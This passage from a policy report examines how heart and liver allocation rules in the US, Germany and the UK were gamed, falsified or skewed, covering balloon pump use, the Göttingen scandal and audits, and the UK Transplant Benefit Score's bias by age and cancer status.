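| 2 | A balloon pump; another temporary pump threaded in through a blood vessel; a total artificial heart; an implanted pump that is malfunctioning |
| 3 | One inotrope at a high dose, or several, with pressure monitoring; certain complications of an implanted pump |
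| 4 | A stable implanted pump; lower-dose inotropes; certain diseases, including congenital heart disease |
| 5 | Waiting for a second organ as well |
| 6 | All other active candidates |

A balloon pump is a catheter with a balloon that inflates and deflates inside the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, to help move blood. The implanted pump in Status 3 and Status 4 is usually a left ventricular assist device (LVAD), which can support a patient for years. Fuery et al. (2021) describe Status 6 patients as having no device, no inotropes, and none of the listed diseases.

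The gap between Status 2 and Status 3 is especially large because the OPTN also changed the distances within which hearts are offered. Hearts are first offered to Status 1 and Status 2 patients within 500 nautical miles of the donor hospital, but to Status 3 patients only within 250.

Khazanie and Drazner describe one patient who could fall on either side of that gap. The patient's systolic blood pressure is below 90, and the heart pumps 1.7 liters of blood a minute for each square meter of body surface. The pressure that indicates how far blood is backing up into the lungs is 20 millimeters of mercury. Two defensible treatments would give this patient different statuses for the same severity of illness. Some physicians would insert a balloon pump, which leads to Status 2, and others would start inotropes, which leads to Status 3.

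### How centers responded

Centers listed more than 25% of new candidates at Status 1 or Status 2, compared with the roughly 6% who would have entered at those levels if doctors had kept treating patients as before.

In *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation Policy* (2020), Parker, Chung and colleagues compared 1,606 adults listed in the five months from December 2017 with 1,567 listed in the same months a year later. The share listed by exception rose by 12 percentage points, the share with balloon pumps by 4 and the share on ECMO by 1.2. The share on low-dose inotropes, which now qualified patients only for a low tier, fell by 18 points.

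Parker's dissertation extends the comparison to 15 months before and after the rule change. To work out what to expect, Parker sorted patients listed under the old rules into the new tiers by their treatments and measurements.

| Status at listing | Expected (of 4,472) | Actual (of 4,498) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 (3.1%) | 206 (4.6%) |
| 2 | 173 (3.9%) | 938 (20.9%) |
| 3 | 796 (17.8%) | 580 (12.9%) |
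| 4 | 2,020 (45.2%) | 1,836 (40.8%) |
| 6 | 1,343 (30.0%) | 938 (20.9%) |

Status 1 and Status 2 together had 831 more patients than expected. Exceptions account for 406 of them and balloon pumps for 363. Some of the gap comes from the method, because Parker assigned every patient who had held a Status 1A exception to Status 3. But there were only 91 such patients, and counting them all as Status 1 or Status 2 would raise the expected share from 7% to 9%.

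Parker expected 99 patients to qualify with a balloon pump, counting only earlier patients whose measurements would have passed the new test for shock. Some of the increase to 462 may therefore reflect doctors taking and recording measurements when a patient would pass. Doctors also used more pumps. The share of patients who had a balloon pump at the time of transplant rose from 13% to nearly 40%, according to Carmack (2023) in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, an OPTN briefing.

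The patients had hardly changed. Average blood flow and lung pressures were almost the same in both periods, and the share with severe functional impairment rose only from 49% to 53%. A study by Anubodh Varshney and colleagues, which Physician's Weekly summarized, compared American transplant centers with hospitals that had no transplant waiting list. Among people admitted with acute heart failure and shock, the odds of receiving a temporary device roughly doubled at the transplant centers after the change. In the other hospitals' cardiac intensive care units, the share of patients receiving one stayed at about 24%. Those units had only 136 admissions, but if new medical evidence had made the devices more popular, their use should have risen there too.

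*Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* reports that most patients with restrictive, hypertrophic or congenital heart disease joined the list at Status 4, the status the new policy provided for them. By the time of transplant they tended to be in Status 2, apparently because doctors had inserted balloon pumps, even though such devices do not usually help patients with these diseases.

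### Differences between centers

After adjusting for patients' characteristics, Parker found that 91 of 96 centers listed significantly more patients at Status 1 or Status 2 than expected. The increase ranged from 4.8 to 50.4 percentage points. The share of a center's patients listed in those tiers ranged from 7.6% to 62.4%. Requests for exceptions at the time of listing rose significantly at 47 centers.

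Earlier work had linked aggressive treatment to the number of competing centers nearby. This time, neither that number nor a center's size made a detectable difference. Practice changed most in areas where Status 1A patients had been getting hearts quickly under the old rules. Parker suggests that centers there were trying to keep up their previous pace. Competition may still have mattered. With hearts traveling up to 500 nautical miles, a center that had been alone in its local area now competed with dozens of others, so counting nearby centers no longer measured competition well.

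The response also grew over time. In the first half of the period after the change, the odds of listing a patient at Status 1 or Status 2 were 5.2 times what Parker expected, and in the second half, 7.9 times. If centers had merely rushed to upgrade a backlog of patients, the effect should have faded.

### Why exceptions increased

After the number of tiers increased, the share of candidates listed by exception rose from 1.7% to 13.8%. Golbus, Ahn and colleagues (2022) reported this in *Increase in Exception and Extension Requests for Higher-Urgency Patients*, which compared nearly three years on each side of the change. The designers had expected fewer exceptions, reasoning that more tiers would leave fewer patients without a suitable one.

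One cause was that Status 2 became much more valuable. Its patients were offered hearts from a far larger area before patients in lower tiers. Each additional patient in Status 2 then lengthened the wait for patients in Status 3 and Status 4, which gave those patients' doctors more reason to seek a higher status for them. Just over half of the heart exception requests that Ahn and colleagues studied were for Status 2.

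The new measurements also excluded some patients. A balloon pump or high-dose inotropes could be enough for Status 1A under the old rules. Under the new rules, a patient with a blood pressure of 92 instead of 89 might fail the test for shock, and a doctor who thought the patient was dying had to ask for an exception.

A stable LVAD now put a patient in Status 4, and without a complication, doctors could do little to move the patient up by the ordinary route. In Ahn and colleagues' data, about 48% of the patients whose centers requested exceptions had an LVAD when they joined the list. Centers also risked very little by requesting an exception, since patients were promoted immediately and boards approved nearly all requests.

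If the test for shock was too strict, many of the exceptions corrected a fault in the policy. But if centers requested them mostly because Status 2 gave their patients higher priority, the exceptions undid the sorting that the test was supposed to achieve. Parker concludes that registry data cannot show which explanation is right. The lower death rates that Golbus and colleagues found among patients with Status 1 exceptions suggest the second, at least for that tier.

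Despite the crowding, sicker patients got hearts sooner after the 2018 policy took effect. Across all of Parker's patients, deaths within 90 days of listing fell from 137 to 68, while the number who received a heart in that time rose from 1,539 to 2,226. Quader and colleagues also report that deaths in the most urgent group fell from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years, but this is weak evidence on its own, because adding healthier patients to a tier lowers its death rate even if nobody is better off.

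### Gaming or advocacy

The OPTN's ethics committee addressed this behavior in *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* (2018), four months before the six tiers took effect. The committee accepted that doctors feel bound to do all they can for their patients, but held that they should not start, increase or continue a treatment "not otherwise indicated for the sole purpose of advancing a patient's status" (quoted in Parker).

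Few doctors would defend choosing a treatment solely to raise a patient's priority, and few would say they do it. A balloon pump for Khazanie and Drazner's patient would support the failing heart as well as bring a transplant sooner, so priority would not be its only purpose. Among Status 2 patients listed between 2018 and 2021, half of those who received a heart got one within about six days. A doctor who expects a heart next week can reasonably prefer a temporary pump to months on drugs or major surgery to implant an LVAD, so the higher priority is part of what makes the pump a good treatment.

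Khazanie and Drazner object to the word "gaming", which they think ignores that a doctor's first duty is to the patient being treated. They don't much like "advocacy" either. Physicians also have self-interested reasons to do more transplants, including their program's reputation, its insurance contracts and the risk that regulators will close a small program after a few unexpected deaths. Drazner had served on the OPTN committee that designed the six tiers, so the objection doesn't come only from doctors who dislike the rules.

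Extra treatment given to raise a patient's priority can harm the patient. In a public radio essay carried by KENW (2016), a doctor asks whether to increase a heart patient's treatment "even beyond what I consider necessary" to move the patient up the list. Catheters and pumps in major blood vessels can cause serious complications, though many patients would accept that risk for higher priority if they understood the odds. Khazanie and Drazner suspect that the dangers of ECMO have kept doctors from using it more widely to reach Status 1.

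Changing treatment to raise one patient's priority also affects other patients, who have not agreed to it. If two people with the same measurements are waiting for the same heart, and only one has a doctor who is willing to insert a pump, the other waits longer because their doctor held back. The differences between centers suggest that this happens often. It is unfair whatever the first doctor's motives were, so arguing about motives does little to settle the matter. Asking individual doctors to hold back doesn't solve the problem, because each one who does puts their own patients at a disadvantage. A rule that binds every center at once would avoid that disadvantage.

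### Drugs before devices

When the OPTN consulted on the six tiers in 2016, people had warned that balloon pumps were easier to insert than some devices that would earn a lower status. The committee tightened the criteria but left the pumps in Status 2, because at that time patients with them died about as often as others in the tier.

The OPTN had used the balloon pump as a sign of how sick a patient was, but it became a poorer sign once it raised a patient's priority, because doctors then had another reason to use it. Balloon pumps accounted for nearly 45% of additions to Status 2 in the first three years of this policy, and the death rate of patients with the pumps came to resemble that of Status 3.

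A subcommittee considered moving balloon pumps down to Status 3. It decided against this because a pump is the best treatment for some patients in severe shock. Under the rules that the OPTN's board approved in December 2023, a center must show instead that drugs had failed first. In the seven days before inserting the pump, doctors must have tried either one inotrope at a high dose or two at lower doses. Within a single 24-hour period in that week, the patient must also have had all three of the following:

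- systolic blood pressure below 90
- blood flow below 2.0 liters a minute per square meter
- a lung pressure reading above 15

Patients in an emergency can qualify without these measurements, for instance if they have needed CPR. Patients who develop a dangerous heart rhythm on inotropes can also qualify without them, an option the committee added after doctors objected to the first draft. Status 2 lasts 14 days. To renew it, the center must generally show that it tried and failed to wean the patient off the pump while the patient was still on inotropes. The same rules cover other temporary pumps inserted through a blood vessel, so that centers would not simply switch devices. The committee left out devices that require major surgery because it believed nobody would implant an artificial heart just to move a patient up a tier.

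Carmack reports that between 65% and 83% of the 2,206 registrations that reached Status 2 with a balloon pump between October 2018 and October 2021 would not have qualified under the new rules. That range probably overstates how many patients the rules would keep out of Status 2. Centers did not have to report inotropes when they listed a patient with a pump, so some patients may have received them without a record. Doctors can also adapt by trying inotropes first. The committee let them decide for how long, although several commenters had asked for a minimum. A center whose patient does not qualify can still request an exception.

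Some commenters objected that patients with balloon pumps were dying less often because the pumps worked. If so, their low death rate does not show that they were healthy enough for a lower tier. The committee did not change the proposal in response. The objection is hard to test because removing the pumps to see what happens would be unethical. But the patients' condition at listing had barely changed while the number of pumps rose several times over, so the treatment's success is unlikely to fully explain the low death rate.

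### Scoring the patient instead of the treatment

The 2023 rules still give patients priority for the treatment they receive, though they now require two treatments in sequence. Ranking heart patients by measurements of their illness, as MELD does for liver patients, would be a more thorough remedy. In 2018 the OPTN thought it lacked the data for such a score.

Researchers have since built one, the 50-point US Candidate Risk Score, which Fatma and colleagues used. It combines five blood tests: bilirubin, sodium, albumin, a measure of kidney function, and a hormone that the heart releases under strain. According to Ahn and colleagues, it predicts deaths over six weeks better than the six tiers do. They propose that, as a first step, review boards use it to check exception requests before patients are promoted, which would not require the OPTN to replace the tiers.

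The score still takes some treatments into account, namely LVADs, ECMO and surgically implanted temporary pumps. It does not directly count balloon pumps, which removes the easiest way to gain priority. But a balloon pump that restores blood flow to the kidneys may improve the patient's blood tests and so lower the score, even though the patient would deteriorate without the pump. Ignoring a treatment can therefore lower the priority of patients who respond well to it, while giving points for it encourages doctors to use it more. Designers have to choose between these two errors for each device. Giving points is safer for more dangerous devices, because doctors are less likely to use them unnecessarily.

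The OPTN had planned to replace the heart tiers with a composite score like the one for lungs, but HRSA's pause on new scores has delayed that work.

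## False patient data and the audits that followed

A doctor who games the rules still has to give the treatment that raises the patient's priority, whereas falsification takes only an untrue entry in a form or database. The best-documented case is from Germany, where investigators began to find in 2012 that doctors at several university hospitals had reported false data about liver patients.

### From Regensburg to Göttingen

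The first allegations concerned a surgeon at the university hospital in Regensburg. *Organ donations* (Müller, 2012) reports that he allegedly falsified data for more than 20 liver patients between 2004 and 2006 and put Jordanian patients on the European waiting list. Prosecutors looked into the conduct at the time and decided it was at most an administrative offense. The hospital tightened its guidelines, and in 2008 the surgeon moved to the university hospital in Göttingen.

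An anonymous caller later told the DSO, the foundation that coordinates organ recovery, about illicit practices at Göttingen. *A revealing scandal* (Rehsmann, 2023) recounts that the DSO passed this on to the commission that audits organ allocation. Police searched the surgeon's home on May 31, 2012, and the press began covering the story that July. *The Silence of Organizations* (Zeier, 2021) reports that prosecutors focused on 26 of 91 cases from 2010 and 2011. They had the surgeon arrested in January 2013, and he spent eleven months in custody.

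### What a false dialysis entry was worth

Many of the false reports concerned dialysis. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a blood test can make failing kidneys look healthier than they are. The original MELD rules therefore set the creatinine value to 4.0 after two dialysis sessions in a week, regardless of the laboratory result.

The patient from the first section had creatinine of 1.5 and a score of 21.04 before rounding. Two invented dialysis sessions change only the creatinine term:

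9.57 × ln(4.0 ÷ 1.5) = 9.57 × 0.981 = 9.39

The new total is 30.43, so the patient's score rises from 21 to 30. The gain depends only on the true creatinine value. It is 13.3 points for a patient with creatinine of 1.0 and 2.8 points for one with 3.0, so the false entry raised scores most for patients with healthy kidneys. In *Regelverstöße in der Transplantationsmedizin*, a lecture on rule-breaking in German transplant medicine, Otto (2013) gives the example of a patient with creatinine of 1.2 whose score would jump from 23 to 34. A lower creatinine ceiling reduces the gain. With creatinine set to 3.0, the ceiling in MELD 3.0, the patient with a score of 21 would gain only 6.6 points under the original weights.

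The rule also discarded the measurement most likely to contradict a false report, but hospitals kept other laboratory results. Urea, a waste product, builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and investigators noticed that many of the supposed kidney patients had normal levels, according to New Matilda's *German Organ Racket Busted*. Dialysis also removes urea, so one normal reading would prove little, but normal readings in many patients are much harder to explain.

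Auditors then agreed with Eurotransplant on what to check in every program. Otto's list includes implausible laboratory values, sudden jumps in MELD, reports of dialysis, requests for standard exceptions and the rule on abstaining from alcohol. Comparing the form with the laboratory's records would not reveal some kinds of falsification, because they corrupt the sample itself. Otto mentions adding urine to blood, which raises creatinine, and putting extra citrate in the tube, which slows clotting and so raises the INR. Other methods were sending in another patient's blood and giving the patient an anticoagulant.

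### Twenty-four liver programs

The commission audited all 24 German liver programs. It found what DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers* calls "systematic and deliberate misstatements" at four of them: Göttingen, Leipzig, Münster and the Technical University's hospital in Munich. The figures below come from Otto. The transplants took place between January 2007 and October 2012.

| Center | Liver transplants | Patients examined | Patients with rule violations |
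|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen | 190 | 105 | 79 |
| Leipzig | 421 | 265 | 76 |
| Munich (Technical University) | 165 | 135 | 38 |
| Münster | 208 | 67 | 26 |
| The other 20 | 5,451 | 610 | 77 |

These figures are often misread as counts of falsified records. Otto's table counts patients with any violation of the guidelines, and many violations were of the alcohol rule. Rehsmann writes that 75% of the cases investigated at Göttingen involved falsified records, which matches the table's 79 of 105. For Leipzig, the table shows 76 patients with violations, while *German transplant group fights to regain public trust* (Stafford, 2013) reports that doctors used manipulated data to move 38 patients up the list between 2010 and 2012. The two figures cover different years, but the gap suggests that the count depends heavily on whether it includes all violations or only manipulated data.

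The audits later extended to other organs. Heilpraxisnet, a German health news site, reported that the commission had found "systematic manipulations and irregularities" in heart transplantation in Berlin, Munich, Heidelberg, Jena and Cologne. Zeier also mentions deviations in lung programs. The suspected cases at Heidelberg involved 33 people who received hearts in 2010 and 2011. According to the student newspaper ruprecht, doctors had deliberately withheld drugs that strengthen the heart from these patients, which moved them up the list.

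### Why nobody stopped it

In January 2013 the president of the German Medical Association, Frank Ulrich Montgomery, spoke of physicians taking bribes, according to Medical Xpress' *Organ transplant scandal prompts calls for German reforms* (2013). In the Göttingen case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice recorded no evidence that the surgeon took improper payments from patients or anyone else (BGH, 2017). The trial court had also not found that his main motive was to raise his case numbers or his reputation.

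Hospitals nevertheless had strong reasons to want more transplants. Otto lists bonus payments, hospital financing, careers and prestige among the causes. Zeier, who heads the kidney department at Heidelberg's university hospital, says a transplant barely covers its costs. But a program has to employ trained staff whether it performs five transplants a year or fifty, so each additional one makes the program more economical. Larger programs also attract research money more easily.

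Rehsmann, an anthropologist, spent 13 months studying German transplant medicine in 2014 and 2015, mainly at one of the clinics involved in the scandal. Its transplant director told her that managers had pushed for more operations and hired a new surgeon. The clinic went from 47 liver transplants a year to 85. He said colleagues elsewhere always asked how many operations he had done, never how many patients had survived. "It is the quantity that counts, not the quality of these operations," he told her. The director, whom investigators had suspended and then cleared, had reason to blame the system, but sociologists who studied the same clinic described similar pressures. They also found that manipulation occurred at programs that already had a good standing, not at those struggling to reach the minimum number of transplants.

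Before the scandal, one doctor alone could decide to put a patient on the waiting list. Transplant staff could enter data directly into the database of Eurotransplant, which ranked patients using the data it received. The audit commission already existed, but Müller reports that the association's investigators had no authority to send their own inspectors into a hospital.

Most colleagues who could have spoken up did not. Zeier says that rumors of manipulation had circulated at the German Transplantation Society's annual meetings for a year or two before 2012. Staff tended to follow the head of their department rather than the official guidelines, and hospitals had no ombudsman who could take a complaint about a superior. Even afterward, people at Rehsmann's clinic hardly discussed what had happened. The head nurse cut the former surgeons' faces out of an information leaflet before giving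 it to a patient.

### Rules that doctors thought unfair

Many of the violations involved patients with alcohol-related cirrhosis. German guidelines barred them from the list until they had gone six months without alcohol, with no exception for patients who would die sooner. Rehsmann argues that the number of such violations should change how the doctors' misconduct is judged, because the rule had little medical justification. The German Medical Association revised the rule in 2015 so that doctors could request an exception in urgent cases. Some of the violations the auditors counted would therefore be allowed today.

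She also discusses falsified records alongside forms of "tinkering" that doctors regarded as normal care. Liver specialists told her that delaying treatment for kidney failure could be in a patient's interest, because failing kidneys raise the score. They described the line as ethically slippery. In these cases, unlike with falsified records, the center reports the patient's real blood results.

Her argument is convincing for the alcohol rule but much less so for false dialysis reports. A doctor who lists a dying patient too early breaks the rule that would exclude that patient. A false dialysis report corrects no particular injustice, and it puts the patient ahead of others whom the formula may have disadvantaged just as much.

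Otto cites a broader excuse, that the system gives livers to people who are too sick to benefit. Survival data gave this some support. Among Eurotransplant recipients in 2007 and 2008, 57.1% of those with a lab score of 35 or more survived a year, compared with 79.0% of those with scores below 20. The American figure for the highest group was 80.8%. Moving healthier patients up the waiting list might have improved average survival. But the falsified entries helped patients according to which hospital treated them, so they were a poor way to fix a formula that applied to everyone.

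### Why the courts acquitted the surgeon

Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with eleven counts of attempted manslaughter, arguing that patients he had pushed down the waiting list might have died. They also charged him with three counts of bodily harm resulting in death, for transplants they considered medically unjustified. The regional court acquitted him on all counts on May 6, 2015 (Landgericht Göttingen, *6 Ks 4/13*), and ordered the state to compensate him for his time in custody. Prosecutors appealed eight of the attempted manslaughter acquittals, and the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) upheld all eight acquittals on June 28, 2017.

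In two of the eight cases, the remaining charge was that the surgeon had listed women with alcohol-related cirrhosis before they had completed six months of abstinence, as a German Medical Association guideline required. The German constitution requires the legislature itself to define crimes, and the statute behind the guideline did not clearly instruct doctors to exclude such patients. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) therefore held that a doctor could not commit attempted homicide merely by breaking the guideline. It also found the six-month rule medically unfounded. Both women would have died within days without a transplant, and expert witnesses estimated that even if half of such patients relapsed, only about 4% would lose the new liver.

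In the other six cases, the surgeon had prompted false dialysis reports. The BGH left open whether the allocation rules protect individual patients or only fairness in general, and decided these cases on intent. When a patient who was passed over dies, the cause of death is liver disease, so the court could have convicted only if it found that the surgeon foresaw and accepted the death of someone who would almost certainly have lived, or lived longer, with that liver.

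The evidence made that hard to show. Patients near the top of the list could expect further offers, and the surgeon said he had trusted that the first patient he displaced would get one in time. That patient's own surgeon might have refused the liver, or the patient might have died in the operation. Events were too unpredictable for him to foresee what would happen to patients further down the list. In individual cases, the trial court had traced what happened to as many as nine displaced patients, but those outcomes could not establish what he had believed beforehand.

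The BGH also doubted that the list was exact enough to support a homicide charge. Laboratories measured the INR so differently that the same patient's score typically varied by three to five points, and sometimes by up to twelve. This was a fair criticism of the score, but false reports, unlike random error, favor a particular doctor's patients.

The acquittal follows from applying homicide law to a harm spread over many people. Suppose each of six false reports had a 5% chance of causing a death. The chance of at least one death would be 26%, yet the doctor could say of each report that it was very unlikely to have caused one. In *Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin*, Duttge calls the public's incomprehension at the verdict understandable, because allocation depends on everyone involved following the rules.

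By then, Parliament had created an offense that does not require prosecutors to prove that anyone else was harmed. Since the summer of 2013, a doctor who deliberately records or reports a patient's condition incorrectly to favor that patient on the list can go to prison for up to two years. The offense could not apply to what the surgeon did in 2010 and 2011. The BGH remarked that creating the offense would have made little sense if such acts had already counted as attempted homicide.

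American authorities had found another way to bring a case without identifying a patient who had missed out on a liver. The federal government sued over the intensive care allegations in Chicago under a civil law against defrauding public health programs, which let it treat the public insurer as the victim. A transplant surgeon at the University of Illinois had reported his own hospital. The university settled for $2 million in 2003, and two other Chicago hospitals paid much smaller sums. The money compensated for false bills, and the case did not include the patients who had been passed over.

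### Listing by committee and regular audits

Germany kept using a score that doctors could falsify, but tried to make this harder to do. From December 2012, the German Medical Association required an additional doctor in listing decisions. Committees that include doctors not involved in the patient's care now make these decisions. Zeier says that treating doctors no longer have access to the Eurotransplant database and that in most centers only transplant coordinators enter data.

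Günter Kirste, then the DSO's medical director, doubted that a second signature would help much, because two people had evidently been involved at Göttingen. He wanted approval from a specialist independent of transplant medicine. According to the trial judgment, Göttingen already had a coordination office that registered patients with Eurotransplant, which supports his doubts about internal checks. A coordinator who enters what the surgeon reports adds little protection. But Hannover's medical school told the news service idw that at least three doctors had always been involved in its transplants, and auditors found no violations among the 30 liver patients they examined there. This is limited evidence from one hospital, but checks by several people may work better where staff feel able to disagree.

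At a meeting in August 2012, the health minister and the transplant organizations agreed that the commission would send auditors to every transplant center at least once every three years, whether or not it suspected anything. An audit team usually has two medical experts and one legal expert, and hospitals know the date in advance. The commission sends its findings to the state authorities, and to prosecutors if it suspects a crime. Since November 2012, staff and patients have also been able to report irregularities to a confidential office, anonymously if they wish.

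The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) published the latest results in *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025* (2025). The commission completed audits of 58 programs and examined the records of 914 recipients, most of them from 2019 to 2021. The report's tables show no violations at any of the programs. In the accompanying press release, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025 der Überwachungskommission und der Prüfungskommission* (2025), the commission's chair, Thomas Schwarz, says it found no signs of manipulation or systematic violations.

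According to a footnote, the zeros in the tables cover only manipulation or systematic violations that led the commission to notify prosecutors. The text describes serious problems below that threshold, which are hard to reconcile with the press release. Only half of the 16 heart programs had registered their patients mostly in line with the rules, and some had made serious errors in requests for high-urgency status. At one heart program, the commission found so many serious deviations that it inferred systematic disregard for the rules and feared that the program had gained an advantage over others. It extended that audit into 2024, along with the audit of a liver program whose defects also looked systematic.

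The audits still seem to have made a difference. Nobody has reported another case like Göttingen, and falsely reporting dialysis for dozens of patients would now be a considerable risk. But the commission examines only samples, and it published findings on 2019 in late 2025, so a program could break the rules for years before anyone outside noticed.

### The fall in donation

The number of organs donated in Germany fell by almost 13% in 2012, to 3,917, according to the Associated Press's *Organ donations fall in Germany after scandal* (2013). The DSO said the scandal had "massively shaken" public trust. Stafford reports that the number of deceased donors fell from 1,200 to 1,046, and that there were 230 in the first quarter of 2013, compared with 281 a year earlier.

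The timing suggests that the scandal explains only part of the fall in 2012. The first quarter of 2012 had 281 donors, 6% fewer than the 2011 quarterly average of 300, and the public didn't hear about Göttingen until months later. At that pace, the year would have ended with 1,124 donors, a drop about half as large as the actual one. The other three quarters averaged 255. This is a rough estimate because donation varies from quarter to quarter, but the steeper fall after the news broke is what one would expect if the scandal had put people off donating.

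Other explanations for Germany's low donation rate concern the DSO and hospital staff rather than public trust. In 2011, an anonymous emailer, apparently a DSO employee, blamed the foundation's poor management, and the DSO later replaced its leadership. Rehsmann notes that some observers blamed hospital staff who were skeptical of transplantation or did little to support it. The scandal could have made that worse, since a doctor who distrusts the waiting list has less reason to approach a grieving family about donation.

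Germany had roughly 575 fewer donated organs in 2012 than in 2011. If the scandal caused even a quarter of that drop, about 140 organs were lost in a single year. A false entry moves a liver from one patient to another, but when a donor is lost, no patient receives the organ.

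## The UK liver score that clinicians could not override

Germany responded to falsified data by putting more people between the treating doctor and the waiting list, while Britain, for different reasons, took away much of the doctor's choice of patient. Until 2018, NHSBT offered each liver to the transplant center in whose zone the donor had died, and doctors there chose the recipient, mainly by need. On March 20, 2018, it launched the National Liver Offering Scheme to treat patients equally wherever they lived and to gain more years of life from the available livers. For most livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria, a computer now ranks adults across the country by the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) and selects the highest-ranked patient. The surgeon can decline the liver for that patient but cannot give it to another.

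### Two predictions and one name

Several groups get offers before the TBS applies. Patients who may die within days come first, then children with a liver cancer called hepatoblastoma, then people who need another organ along with the liver. If the liver is good enough to split, children and very small adults are offered its left lobe.

After that, under NHSBT's policy, the computer chooses at random between two lists. It has a 90% chance of picking the list of adults with chronic liver disease or the liver cancer HCC, who are ranked by TBS, and a 10% chance of picking the list of patients with "variant syndromes," such as unbearable itching, who are ranked by waiting time. The 10% matches the share of new patients who have these syndromes.

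The TBS comes from two statistical models, which Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, built from national registry records. One predicts survival on the waiting list and the other survival after a transplant. Each starts from a survival curve for a reference patient, originally a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease in the waiting-list model for people without cancer. The computer then adjusts the curve for the ways in which the actual patient differs. In models of this kind, the chance of being alive at time t is

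S(t) = S₀(t)^r

where S₀ is the reference patient's chance and r is the actual patient's risk relative to the reference. If the reference patient has a 60% chance of surviving a year on the list, someone with twice the risk has a chance of 0.6², or 36%.

Adding up these chances for every day of the next five years gives an expected number of days alive, which can be at most 1,826. The score is the difference between two such totals:

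TBS = expected days with this liver − expected days without a transplant

A patient who can expect 1,580 days with the liver and 600 without it scores 980. The computer repeats the calculation for every patient on the list whose weight is within 20 kilograms of the donor's.

In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues count 28 variables in the original formula. The present policy lists 22. Four of these, including tumor size, apply only to patients with HCC. Another, donor type, currently makes no difference because every liver on this route comes from the same type of donor.

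If the center declines a liver for the named patient, it is offered to the next patient on the list. Doctors decline often: according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which runs to September 2025, half of all donors needed two or more named offers and one needed 18. Sixty-nine patients had 11 or more offers each, and one had 34. The score therefore decides who is offered a liver first, but clinical judgment still has a large effect on who receives it.

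### What a five-year window leaves out

Suppose two patients match the same liver. One is 30 and would live 3 years without a transplant and 33 with one. The other is 62 and would live 1 year without a transplant and 13 with one. The real models use probabilities, but fixed lifespans make the arithmetic easier to follow.

| Years counted | Years gained by the 30-year-old | Years gained by the 62-year-old |
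|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 15 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 17 | 12 |
| Whole life | 30 | 12 |

In one example, a liver would give a younger patient 30 extra years and an older patient 12. With a five-year window, the score counts only 2 of those years for the younger patient and 4 for the older one, so the older patient gets the offer. The score leaves out any years gained after the fifth year, and younger patients have more of those to gain. Only a much longer window would help. These two patients would score equally with a 15-year window, but predictions that far ahead would be much less certain.

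The designers set the cap at five years because they had good data for only that long. A patient group objected in 2015, before the scheme began. It pointed out that children had priority for small livers while young adults had to compete with everyone else, and that the cap would understate what young adults stood to gain. "Younger patients have not yet had the chance to live their lives," it wrote, in a submission that Narayanan and colleagues quote. The cap remained when the scheme launched in 2018 and after it was revised in 2022.

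Researchers in Edinburgh later measured how much age affected the TBS. They calculated scores using data from 1,808 people whom the city's transplant unit had assessed since 2002, supplemented with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker by their blood tests than patients aged 25 to 49, with a median MELD of 16 in both groups, but their median TBS was 1,317, compared with 706 for the younger group.

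Nearly all of the gap came from the waiting-list model, which predicted median survival without a transplant of 263 days for older patients and 861 days for younger patients. The second model predicted 1,599 and 1,573 days with a transplant. As Narayanan and colleagues point out, the cap compresses almost everyone's predicted survival after surgery to around four and a half years, so the second model hardly affects the ranking. In practice, the score mostly measures urgency, although it is meant to measure benefit.

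This makes the age effect harder to judge than the example suggests. If older people with the same blood results do die that much sooner, putting them first saves lives in the short run. But the model has little evidence for the long survival it predicts for younger patients. Most people receive a transplant, die or leave the list within two years, so the registry contains few deaths after that.

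Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, seems to have exaggerated when he told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill." The evidence is in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper on how to revise the score. It compares what happened to 1,194 patients from the scheme's first year with a simulation of the revised score.

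| Age | Patients | Received a liver | Received a liver in the simulation | Died or became too sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–29 | 96 | 51% | 39% | 1% |
| 30–39 | 109 | 39% | 38% | 6% |
| 40–49 | 171 | 38% | 31% | 2% |
| 50–59 | 409 | 45% | 41% | 5% |
| 60–69 | 379 | 55% | 63% | 7% |

Young adults did get livers, though the simulated score clearly favored people in their sixties. The last column offers some support for the scheme's defenders, since only one of the 96 youngest adults died or became too sick for surgery. But that figure doesn't measure the other ways waiting harms a young person. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organizations, someone who received a liver at 39 describes waiting more than three years, too ill to work for much of it.

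Patients had little chance of learning about this. Sarah Meredith was 31 and had several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis, when the *Financial Times* told her story in November 2023. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of it, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and saw how much age affected the score. No doctor could override it, and she had nobody to appeal to.

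### Cancer patients who looked safe

The waiting-list model was more plainly wrong for cancer patients. Statisticians had fitted it separately to people with and without HCC. Adding a tumor to a patient's details raised their predicted survival without a transplant, which lowered the calculated benefit of a transplant and therefore the patient's rank. Neither set of weights looked wrong on its own, so the error showed only when someone ran the same patients through both.

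In its 2021 paper, NHS Blood and Transplant reported that people with hepatocellular carcinoma (HCC) made up 21% of the waiting list and received 12% of the livers. When statisticians simulated the scheme as it then stood, a cancer patient ranked first for only 5% of livers.

How often a cancer patient came first for a liver depended heavily on a technical setting, the year in which the reference patient had joined the list. Using one set of updated records, the statisticians found that a cancer patient came first for 3% of livers with the earliest year and 21% with the latest. Estimated deaths on the list differed by only six, so the number of deaths barely reflected the shift of livers from one group of patients to another.

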